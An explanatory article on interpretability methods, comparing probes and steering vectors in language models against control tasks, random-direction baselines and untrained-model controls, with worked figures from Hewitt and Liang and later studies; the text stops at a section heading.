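# Control tasks and random-direction baselines for probing and activation steering

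## What a probe or a steering experiment claims, and what a control rules out

Probing and activation steering are techniques for studying the inside of a neural network, and researchers use both heavily on large language models. A probe is a small classifier trained on the network's internal numbers, called activations, to test whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is true. Steering alters the activations while the network runs, to test whether its behaviour changes. Both techniques tend to give high scores, but a high score alone is weak evidence, because a flexible classifier can fit almost anything and a large enough change in any direction will disturb a network's output. A control is a comparison run in which the proposed explanation cannot be true, so its score must have some other cause.

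### Activations, layers and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of processing stages, the layers. The vector that the network computes for a token at a given layer is that token's activation there. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds something to the activation and leaves the rest in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ as

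h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP(h′_ℓ)

Here Attn, the attention module, moves information between tokens. The MLP then transforms each token's vector separately, starting from h′_ℓ, the sum of the first two terms. The running total is called the residual stream, and much probing and steering work uses it. In one common model with seven billion parameters, each of these vectors has 3,584 entries, so an activation is a point in 3,584-dimensional space and a "direction" is an arrow in that space.

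To train a probe, a researcher collects texts with known labels, runs the model on them, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the activation. The model stays fixed. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of offsets, and g is a function that turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to make the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. An MLP probe is a small neural network with one or more nonlinear stages between the activation and the output, so it can find patterns that a linear probe cannot. Researchers usually score both kinds by their accuracy on examples left out of training.

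Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which can't be called high or low without a comparison. If 85% of the examples share one label, always guessing that label scores 85. The score also depends on the probe, the model, and the data used for each. Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, argues that a good score supports the claim that the activations have features that predict the property, and that a particular family of classifiers can use them after a particular kind of training. These features must also hold up on new examples and do better than some baseline representation. He warns against concluding more than this, because a network trained on a camera's pictures may learn to recognise objects, but nobody would say that the camera had learned to recognise them.

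### Steering vectors

The commonest way to get a steering vector is difference in means. The researcher runs the model on texts that show some behaviour and on contrasting texts that do not, averages the activations of each set at the same layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a vector v. While the model responds to a new prompt, the researcher changes the activation x at that layer,

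x → x + αv

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The factor α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, used a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". When they added the difference between the two prompts' activations, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over many pairs to reduce noise. Each pair was one multiple-choice question, ending once with the answer letter for the behaviour and once with the letter for its opposite. They added the averaged vector at every token after the user's prompt.

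They also tried every layer and looked for the largest effect, which came at about layer 13 in the smaller of their two models. They measured that effect on the 50 held-out test questions themselves. The real vector's result is therefore the best across all layers, and comparing it with a control vector tried once at a single layer is unfair to the control.

### Three claims that papers run together

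A claim such as "the model represents honesty along this direction" can mean that a classifier can recover information about honesty from the activations. It can also mean that the model uses this information, so that changing it would change the output, or that this direction carries the information better than other directions do. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

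Probing tests whether information can be read from a model's activations, and two controls check for other explanations of a probe's accuracy. The probe may have learned the task itself, so researchers also train it on a control task, with the same inputs and label set but randomly assigned labels, to measure how well it can learn arbitrary labels. Selectivity is the gap between the two accuracies. The information may also have been easy to recover before the model learned anything, since the input words already carry a good deal, so researchers repeat the analysis on a network with random or randomised weights, the untrained-model control. Neither control shows whether the model uses the information. Belinkov stresses that the model and the probe are trained separately, and an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

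Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the model's activations. Amnesic probing does this by deleting what the probe reads. For a linear probe with direction w, it replaces the activation h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which removes the part of h that lies along w, and then checks whether the model performs worse. A drop suggests that the model was using the information. If performance doesn't drop, the result is less conclusive, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. The control removes an equal amount of something arbitrary, since any damage may hurt performance.

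A probe score can overstate or understate what a model relies on. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes and then copied single activations from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations had no effect. In the middle layers, probes decoded the count poorly from the same kind of patch, but copying one activation from a two-object image into a one-object run changed the answer from one to two. The experiment used one small model and artificial images.

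Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while it was under instructions to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Removing features that both weighed heavily in the probe and strongly influenced the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the true/false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The 27% was a high point, and across five repeats with 23 features the averages were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%. The ordering is therefore solid, but the gap between the first two groups is smaller on average than in the 27% result.

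Steering is also an intervention, but it supports the claim of use only indirectly. It shows that later layers respond to the added vector, but not that the model ever produces a similar vector by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is no improvement and 1 is the gain from copying in the activations of a correct run at every later layer. The steering vectors scored 0.544 in Qwen and 0.824 in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between a failing run and a correct one. When the researchers shrank the vectors to natural length, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.017.

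The same experiment is a good test of whether the particular direction matters, because the researchers also tried other vectors of the same length, a precaution known as norm matching. In Llama, the four alternatives scored between −0.316 and 0.085 against the real vector's 0.824. In Qwen, a random direction scored 0.175, well below the real vector's 0.544. A steering vector for an entirely different task scored 0.665. With only the random direction for comparison, the Qwen vector would have passed as special. (Each model had one task at one layer, so the contrast is no guide to Qwen and Llama in general.)

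A direction that outperforms its baselines may still represent something other than the concept it is named for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected", then kept the vectors fixed and reshuffled which letter meant what. Under one reshuffling, steering still moved the model's preference between the original letters by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, while its preference between the intended meanings moved by −0.33. Both figures are after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. Comparison with a random direction cannot detect this kind of error because the vector does have a specific effect, though not the intended one. The result varied with the material, and on another dataset of moral judgements the steering followed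 the meaning.

Even in principle, behaviour alone can't single out one steering vector if later layers ignore some component of the activation, because adding that component to the vector doesn't change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this under a linear approximation. They also report that adding random perpendicular vectors made a negligible difference in practice, but this result is narrow because the added vectors had length one and the original steering vector was still there in full. An experimenter can only show that a direction does better than a stated set of alternatives, so the choice of alternatives is a large part of the claim.

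### Control share

A convenient measure, though not a standard one, puts the comparison into a single number:

control share = (control effect − baseline) / (reported effect − baseline)

All three quantities are scores on the same scale. The baseline is chance accuracy for a probe and the unsteered score for steering. A share of 0 means that the control scored no better than the baseline, and a share of 1 means that it reproduced the whole reported effect.

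Suppose a probe classifies words as nouns or verbs, with equal numbers of each, so chance accuracy is 50%. It scores 90% on the real labels and 62% on a control task. The control share is (62 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 12/40 = 0.30, so memorization by the probe could account for about 30% of its above-chance accuracy on the real labels.

In an invented example, a steering vector meant to make a model refuse requests raises refusals from 20 to 70 out of 100 prompts. A random vector of the same length raises them to 30, so the control share is (30 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 0.20. A vector built by the same method from texts about cooking raises them to 55, which gives a control share of 0.70. Both figures are correct, so a control share is not very informative unless the control is named.

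Shih and colleagues use a similar score, but they divide by the gain from copying in correct activations instead of by the reported effect. Dividing a control's score by the steering vector's score gives the control share. In Qwen, the control share is 0.32 for the random direction and 1.22 for the vector from the other task, so the other task's vector worked better than the one meant for the task.

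Control shares can also be negative, because a random vector can move the outcome in the opposite direction from the real one. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector lowered the outcome labeled SOCIAL by 6.58 percentage points compared with no steering. At the same strength, the reported differences imply that the real vector raised the outcome by about 17 points in one direction and lowered it by about 24 in the other. The random vector's control share is therefore −0.38 for pushing up and 0.27 for pushing down, a difference that testing only one sign would have missed. The study used only one random direction, which it calls a limited control.

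The ratio of the control's effect to the reported effect is misleading when the reported effect is tiny. Suppose steering moves a score from 50 to 53 prompts out of 100. A control that reaches 51 has a ratio of 0.33 and one that reaches 54 has a ratio of 1.33, but a difference of three prompts is well within the noise. The ratio is even more misleading when the reported effect has the wrong sign. With their larger model, Panickssery and colleagues measured sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, at 0.63 without steering and 0.60 with the vector that should have increased it. The denominator is then negative, so any control that happened to lower the score would look like a partial success.

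A ceiling on the score can also distort the control share. In the same experiments the refusal score was already 0.78 before steering and rose to 0.86, on a scale that stops at 1. Suppose much stronger steering raised the score to 0.99 with the real vector and 0.95 with a random one. The control share would be 0.17/0.21, or 0.81. At half the strength the two scores might be 0.90 and 0.80, for a share of 0.17. The real vector is far better in both cases, but at the higher strength the ceiling hides much of its advantage. It helps to test at several strengths and to use a measure without a ceiling, such as the difference in log-probability between two answers. The three raw scores should still appear next to the share, since readers can calculate the share from them but can't recover them from the share.

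The table lists the main controls with the claim each one bears on.

| Control | Claim | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or commonest-label score | Readable | Guessing does as well |
| Control task | Readable | The probe memorised the labels |
| Untrained-model control | Readable | The information was easy to recover before any training |
| Removing random directions or features, equal in number | Used | Any damage of this size changes the behaviour |
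| Isotropic random direction (every direction equally likely), same length | This direction | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Covariance-matched random direction (varies as real activations do), same length | This direction | Any push along the model's usual lines of variation has the effect |
| Unrelated-contrast vector (same recipe, unrelated texts), same length | This direction | Any vector from this recipe has the effect |
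| Same vector, answer letters reshuffled | This direction | The vector favours a letter, whatever it stands for |

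## Testing a probe against a control task

Suppose a probe trained to tell nouns from verbs scores 90%. It may be detecting part of speech in the activations, or it may be identifying each word and applying a label memorised in training, such as "noun" for "dog" and "verb" for "eat". Accuracy on new sentences can't distinguish these explanations, because new sentences mostly contain words the probe was trained on. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate a probe can be through memorising words alone. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks rather than transformers, but the method works for any model that computes a vector for each word, and researchers were still adapting it in late 2026.

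### The procedure

A word type is a distinct word in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four types, because "the" occurs twice. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang used the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of grammatically annotated English sentences.

1. Count how often each tag occurs in the real data.
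2. For every word type v, draw one tag at random, using those frequencies as the odds. Call it C(v).
3. Give every token of v the tag C(v), whatever the context, in the training and test sentences alike.
4. Train a fresh probe of the same design, on the same activations and with the same settings, to predict the new tags. Score it on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

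Control share uses the same two accuracies, so each measure follows from the other once the chance level is known:

selectivity = (1 − control share) × (real accuracy − chance accuracy)

The noun-verb probe with a control share of 0.30 scored 40 points above chance, so its selectivity is 0.70 × 40, or 28 points.

Random labels must be assigned differently for some tasks, such as dependency edge prediction, where the probe predicts which other word each word attaches to grammatically, as "red" attaches to "car" in "a red car". The label is a position in the sentence, and a random position fixed for each word type might not exist in a shorter sentence. Hewitt and Liang instead gave each word type one of three behaviours with equal odds: always attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

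### Why the labels need both structure and randomness

The control labels are structured because each word has the same label everywhere, so a probe can learn the label in one sentence and use it in another. The labels are also random, so a word's meaning, spelling and grammar don't predict its label, and the model can't have learned it beforehand.

The example corpus has ten words, in the sentences "the guards walk the dogs" and "the walk tired the dogs". Determiners (here only "the") and nouns each make up 40% of the tokens and verbs 20%, so each of the five word types gets a control label drawn at random with those probabilities. The last column of the table shows the result of drawing a separate label for every token instead.

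| Token | Real label | Control label (one draw per word type) | One draw per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | noun | noun |
| guards | noun | determiner | determiner |
| walk | verb | determiner | noun |
| the | determiner | noun | determiner |
| dogs | noun | verb | verb |
| the | determiner | noun | verb |
| walk | noun | determiner | determiner |
| tired | verb | noun | noun |
| the | determiner | noun | noun |
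| dogs | noun | verb | determiner |

Suppose a probe is trained on the first sentence and tested on the second. A probe that memorises each word's label gets four of the five control labels right. The fifth word, "tired", doesn't occur in the first sentence, and the probe's best guess for it is right 40% of the time, so its highest expected accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 88%. In general, the ceiling on control accuracy is the share of test tokens whose word type also occurs in the training data, plus the remaining share times chance accuracy. On the real task, the same probe gets "walk" wrong, because the word is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, and labelling it correctly requires information about context.

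A control task measures memorisation only if it has structure, meaning that each word keeps the same label wherever it appears. In the last column, "the" is labelled as a noun, a determiner, a verb and a noun again, so nothing a probe learns from the first sentence helps with the second. The best expected score is 40%, whether the probe is linear or a huge neural network. Selectivity then rises to real-task accuracy minus chance, so even a probe that memorises heavily looks selective.

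If the control task's labels are not random, its score no longer measures only the probe. For example, the task might label every word ending in "s" as a verb. Word endings help a model predict text, so its activations probably already encode them, and a high control score would reflect the model as much as the probe.

Recent work often drops the structure from control tasks. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, which is a common shorthand. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark a random answer letter from A to D and trained probes with five-fold cross-validation. At the position where the model produces its answer, accuracy was more than 25 points higher on the real answers than on the random ones, which is good evidence that the answer is readable there. But questions in the test fold have no counterpart in training,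 so a probe can't learn their random labels, and control accuracy should be near 25% whatever the probe's capacity. The comparison therefore can't rule out an over-flexible probe.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, using ten shuffles and three random seeds. On its Parity task, the control probes stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, against a baseline of 0.500, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997. This kind of control can help detect leaks between training and test data, and probes that gain from position alone, but it doesn't measure memorisation in Hewitt and Liang's sense.

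### What Hewitt and Liang found on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on ELMo's first layer with 39,832 sentences and scored them on held-out ones. For tagging, they compared a linear probe with MLP probes that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by passing their two vectors through a single weight matrix. The table gives accuracies in percent under three settings: the defaults, dropout (switching off a random 40% of the probe's inputs and hidden units at each training step), and settings they picked by hand for high selectivity. Differences of 0.1 are due to rounding.

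| Probe | Setting | Tagging: real | Control | Selectivity | Edges: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear / bilinear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| | Picked | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
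| | Picked | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | Default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| | Dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| | Picked | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The default probes have nearly the same accuracy on real tagging but differ by more than 20 points on the control task. For any chance level between 0 and 20%, the control share is about 0.7 for the linear probe and 0.95 for the MLP with one hidden layer. The MLP could have got nearly all of its tagging score by memorising words, though the control doesn't show that it did. The linear probe is better, but it still learned random tags for 71.2% of the tokens.

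On dependency edges the one-hidden-layer MLP beat the bilinear probe by 3.3 points and did even better on the random task. (Hewitt and Liang's text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7. Their table has 6.6, which is what the accuracies imply, and lists 16.7 for the version with dropout.)

Whether limiting the probe helped depended on the method and the task. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered tagging accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6, so most of those units had mainly added capacity to memorise. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also raised selectivity on tagging, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words, but it lowered accuracy too much on edges. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked best on edges. Stopping training early did little for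 tagging but helped the MLPs on edges.

Dropout was the most popular way of regularising probes at the time, and it slightly lowered the MLPs' selectivity on tagging. But it raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 and more than doubled the bilinear probe's. For the bilinear probe, it worked better than the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang picked. They also found that no method worked across a broad range of settings, so a probe with the usual amount of regularisation may still be able to memorise a lot.

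The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten of each on tagging and read through the errors. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns inside phrases, while the linear probes were better at singular names. In "Environmental Systems Co.", for example, the MLPs tended to tag "Systems" as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs picked up two clues, that the word looks plural and that it belongs to a name, and combined them into a tag that the activations don't support. This explanation is a guess from reading examples, but it illustrates how a probe could make an inference that a researcher would attribute to the model.

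Control tasks also change how layers compare. Earlier studies had found that probes tag slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2 on the first layer and 96.6 on the second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second, which implies control accuracies of 71.2 and 65.2. A probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input, and this may explain the entire 0.6-point lead. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* concludes that the result reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better but doesn't settle it.

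Hewitt and Liang say that selectivity is consistently higher on the second layer than on the first across probes and tasks. Their table has one exception, the bilinear probe on edges, which has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

Selectivity figures are hard to compare between papers. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, ran the tagging control on RoBERTa, an early transformer. Their MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 96% on the real task and 63% on the control, a selectivity of 33 points, compared with 4.5 for Hewitt and Liang's default MLP. They used 17 tags instead of 45 and a different corpus, and they stopped training the control probe after as many steps as the real one had taken. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap, so the gap isn't evidence that RoBERTa represents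 parts of speech better than ELMo.

### Why even a linear probe can fit random labels

Linear probes have a reputation for being too simple to memorise anything, but in a high-dimensional space they have plenty of room. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out how much. Take N points in d dimensions and give each one of two labels. There are 2^N ways to do this. The theorem counts how many of them a flat boundary through the origin can separate perfectly, with all the points of one label on one side and all the rest on the other:

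C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

The count is the same wherever the points lie, as long as they are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first N points that some boundary separates. The new point falls on one side of that boundary, which gives one separable labelling of N + 1 points. If a separating boundary can also pass exactly through the new point, then tilting it slightly either way puts the point on either side, which gives two. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so there are C(N, d−1) labellings of this kind. Hence

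C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

A single point can take either label, so C(1, d) = 2, and repeating the step gives the formula. For three points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 separable labellings out of 8.

When N is at most d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient of N−1. These add up to 2^(N−1), and doubling gives 2^N, so every labelling is separable. When N = 2d, the sum includes half of the coefficients, so half of all labellings are separable. This is why Cover put the capacity of such a boundary at 2d points. A normal probe also has an offset b, which lets the boundary miss the origin and counts as one extra dimension.

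Suppose d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, and we have one activation for each of 300 prompts. There are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, ways to label the prompts true or false, and for each labelling some linear probe gets all 300 right. The same holds for any number of prompts up to 4,096. Beyond that, the share of labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly stays close to 1 until the number of prompts nears 8,192, then falls sharply. Orhan's approximation for large numbers of prompts gives about 98% at 8,000 prompts, 50% at 8,192 and 1% at 8,400.

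Real activations can break the condition. Two prompts may produce identical vectors, or all the vectors may lie in a flat subspace of r dimensions, so that r replaces d. A penalty on the weights also keeps a probe from fitting some labels it could otherwise fit. But a few hundred prompts are so far below 4,096 that the margin is usually large.

The theorem doesn't directly explain the 71.2% on ELMo, because the Penn Treebank has far more tokens than ELMo's vectors have dimensions. The probe probably reaches that accuracy because tokens of the same word share a label and their activations have something in common, so it has to fit words more than tokens. A modest number of common words makes up much of any text.

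Perfect training accuracy on a few hundred prompts is therefore no evidence, because a probe could fit coin-flip labels perfectly too. It also doesn't determine the answer on a new prompt. Cover's earlier report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), calls a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training data perfectly put it in different classes. With N no larger than d, every new point is ambiguous. For large d and randomly chosen separable labels, the probability of ambiguity stays near 1 until N passes 2d, then falls as 1/(N/d − 1). At d = 4,096, half of new points would still be ambiguous after 12,288 training examples, and a tenth after 45,056.

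Cover's theorem doesn't account for two things that help real probes. Examples from the same category tend to cluster, and training tends to put the boundary midway between the clusters. A probe that does well on new prompts must be benefiting from something like this, and only held-out accuracy can detect it.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained 1,272 MLP probes on activations from six language models, across 12 simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. A prediction counted as a hit if the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses. On the training data, 591 probes had a hit rate of at least 0.95, but 426 of those had a hit rate below 0.10 on the test data.

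Ordinary held-out accuracy is enough to expose this failure, though Nadaf presents it as the one control tasks exist to catch. His control task was useful for a different problem. In six cases, all involving the colours of objects, the probes scored above 0.82, but the control scored as high or higher. There are few common colours, so a probe that has only learned which ones are frequent will often have the right one in its top ten. Held-out accuracy is the minimum check, but it misses shortcuts that work equally well on the training and test data.

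### Choosing what to randomise, and how

A control task should assign random labels to units whose labels the probe could memorise, and those units have to recur in both the training and the test data. For part-of-speech tagging, the unit is the word type. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, needed a different unit. They asked a model to reason step by step, copied single activations from that reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained a probe to predict this outcome from the activation alone. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position.

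Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built one control that gave each position in the reasoning a fixed random label, and another that shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 is chance). On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks, the fixed-label controls 0.615 and the shuffled controls 0.552. The fixed-label controls thus reached 34% of the real probes' margin over chance and the shuffled controls 15%, so position explains part of the result but not most of it. All the activations from one question went into the same fold, so a probe couldn't benefit from having seen other parts of the same text. Positions still recurred across folds, so probes could learn the fixed labels.

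When a label belongs to a whole sentence, there may be no obvious unit to assign random labels to. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) used the word-type control for tagging. They used untrained networks as the comparison for news topics, where each article has one label, and for names, which can span several words. Another option is to test surface cues directly. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) did this by training a classifier on short character strings from the text, without using the model.

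Often, though, something does recur across examples, as when a truth probe is trained on several statements about each of 200 cities. A control that gives each city a random "true" or "false" label measures how much the probe could gain by recognising the city.

The random labels should follow the real label distribution. Suppose 90% of the real labels are "harmless" and a probe scores 95%, only 5 points better than always answering "harmless". If the control draws its two labels with equal odds, a control probe might score 60%, which gives a misleading selectivity of 35 points. With labels drawn at 90 to 10, the control probe would score at least about 90%, so selectivity would be at most about 5 points. Hewitt and Liang thought the exact distribution was not crucial for their 45 tags, but it is crucial with two lopsided classes. Drawing one label per word matches the distribution only on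 average, because a single common word can shift it. In the ten-word corpus, "the" alone decides 40% of the labels. Several independent draws show how much the control score varies with the draw.

What the control can measure depends on whether the test words also occur in the training data. If they all do, the probe can use memorised labels for every test word. If none do, control accuracy falls to chance, and the probe's accuracy on the real task is itself evidence against memorisation. A useful report gives results for both kinds of split, along with the ceiling on control accuracy, because selectivity rises whenever the ceiling falls.

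The figures from Aduah and Meyer may be an example of this. All seven of their models had their highest selectivity on isiXhosa, between 31 and 43 points. One of them, AfriBERTa, had no isiXhosa in its training data, yet its selectivity was 30.9 points on isiXhosa and at most 18.9 on each of the other five languages. isiXhosa packs a lot of grammar into single words, so many test words probably did not appear in the probe's training data. That would lower the control score, and so raise selectivity, without the model representing isiXhosa any better. A comparison between languages, or between corpora of different sizes, needs the ceiling for each.

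More training data raises control accuracy, as a larger probe does, because the data cover more words and the probe sees each word more often, which makes memorising easier. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest repeating the analysis with a tenth of the data. If control accuracy drops while accuracy on the real task barely changes, the smaller set gives a more informative probe. If both drop, as may happen with a harder task such as predicting dependency edges, the smaller set helps little.

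The sensible course is to choose the most selective probe whose accuracy is within a small, stated margin of the best, and to make that choice on different data from those used for the final scores. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer a hidden layer of 10 units over one of 1,000, since the larger probe scored 0.1 points higher. Choosing only for selectivity would rule out the MLPs on dependency edges, where even the restrained two-layer MLP beat the bilinear probe by 1.8 points and where Hewitt and Liang concluded that some information about sentence structure isn't linearly readable. Hewitt and Liang appear to have picked their settings on the development set, where they also report their scores, so their improved selectivities are probably slightly too high.

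Mehrafarin and Konstas gave each control probe the weight penalty they had chosen for the real one, so their control measures what that particular probe could have memorised. Tuning the control separately, for its own best score, measures the most that a probe of this type could memorise. This harsher test suits a claim about a whole family of probes, such as "linear probes can't memorise this". For a claim about one trained probe, using the same settings for both probes is the fair comparison, provided both train to convergence. A control probe that stops early may score low only because random labels take longer to learn.

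## When selectivity misleads, and what to measure instead

Several groups have shown since 2020 that selectivity can fail to isolate the part of a probe's score that comes from the model. Some reject the control task itself, while others keep it but find that the control-task score depends on the model as well as the probe. For some labels, selectivity is negative.

### The objection from information theory

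Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the idea of holding a probe back at all. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another (a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty):

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the label and R the activation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. No probe can get its average loss, measured in bits, below H(T | R). Every trained probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however large, and asking whether the activations encode the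 task or the probe learned it is a false choice.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks directly, for removing the ambiguity that makes part-of-speech tagging hard. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table with a default answer for unseen words. Choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising words.

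One reply is that selectivity penalises memorisation by the probe, not by the model. If a model has learned that "guards" is usually a noun, its activations for nouns should have something in common that a low-capacity probe can find. The objection about ambiguity is stronger. The control can be easier than the real task, which makes the comparison unreliable for labels that depend heavily on context.

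As an alternative, they propose a control function, which throws away everything in an activation except the identity of the word. The gain is the information lost in doing so:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

The gain from context can be estimated as the loss of a probe that gets only the word minus the loss of a probe that gets the full activation. "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" (Pimentel et al., 2020) tested this on multilingual BERT, a transformer trained on many languages, and represented the bare word by its fastText vector, which is the same in every sentence. On English part-of-speech tags, the loss was 0.39 bits with the word alone and 0.23 bits with the full activation, a gain of 0.16 out of 3.61 bits of initial uncertainty. The gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. The true gain can't be negative, because discarding information can't add any,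 so the negative estimates must come from probes that fell short of the ideal. When the word-only probe learned its word vectors from the tagging data instead, the gain was positive in all eleven languages, at 0.22 to 0.99 bits. The estimated gain therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

Pimentel and colleagues themselves also point out an awkward consequence of the theory. Two different sentences practically never produce identical activations, so an ideal probe could recover the whole sentence from its activations. The activations then hold exactly as much information about any label as the raw text does, and a perfect probe measures the language instead of the model. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, conclude that mutual information is the wrong target. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, but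 the readable version is far more useful. Hewitt and colleagues instead measure the information that a stated family of probes, such as all linear ones, can use, which makes the limit on the probe part of the hypothesis. Pimentel and colleagues reach a fairly similar position when they call for work on how easily a probe can extract information.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the same theory to defend control tasks. A probe's average loss splits into three parts:

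loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits by which the trained probe falls short of a perfect one. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that fits well, so Hewitt and Liang's distinction is valid. Subtracting the real loss from the control loss gives

control loss − real loss = I(T; R) − (KL on the real task − KL on the control) + constant

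The control function leads to the same error term, apart from constants. Both methods therefore work when the probe falls short by similar amounts in both runs, but nobody can calculate the KL terms to check. (The derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the activations, which is wrong if an activation identifies its word. The algebra survives, because the term in question is a constant in that case too.)

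The two approaches are close in theory, but the experiments don't show that they pick the same probes. Zhu and Rudzicz scored over 10,000 probe configurations by selectivity and by gain and report that the two criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations between them were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). They call these figures comparable to the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion, but those correlations were only 0.06 to 0.18. Switching from accuracy to loss therefore reorders the probes about as much as switching methods does.

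### Control accuracy depends on the model too

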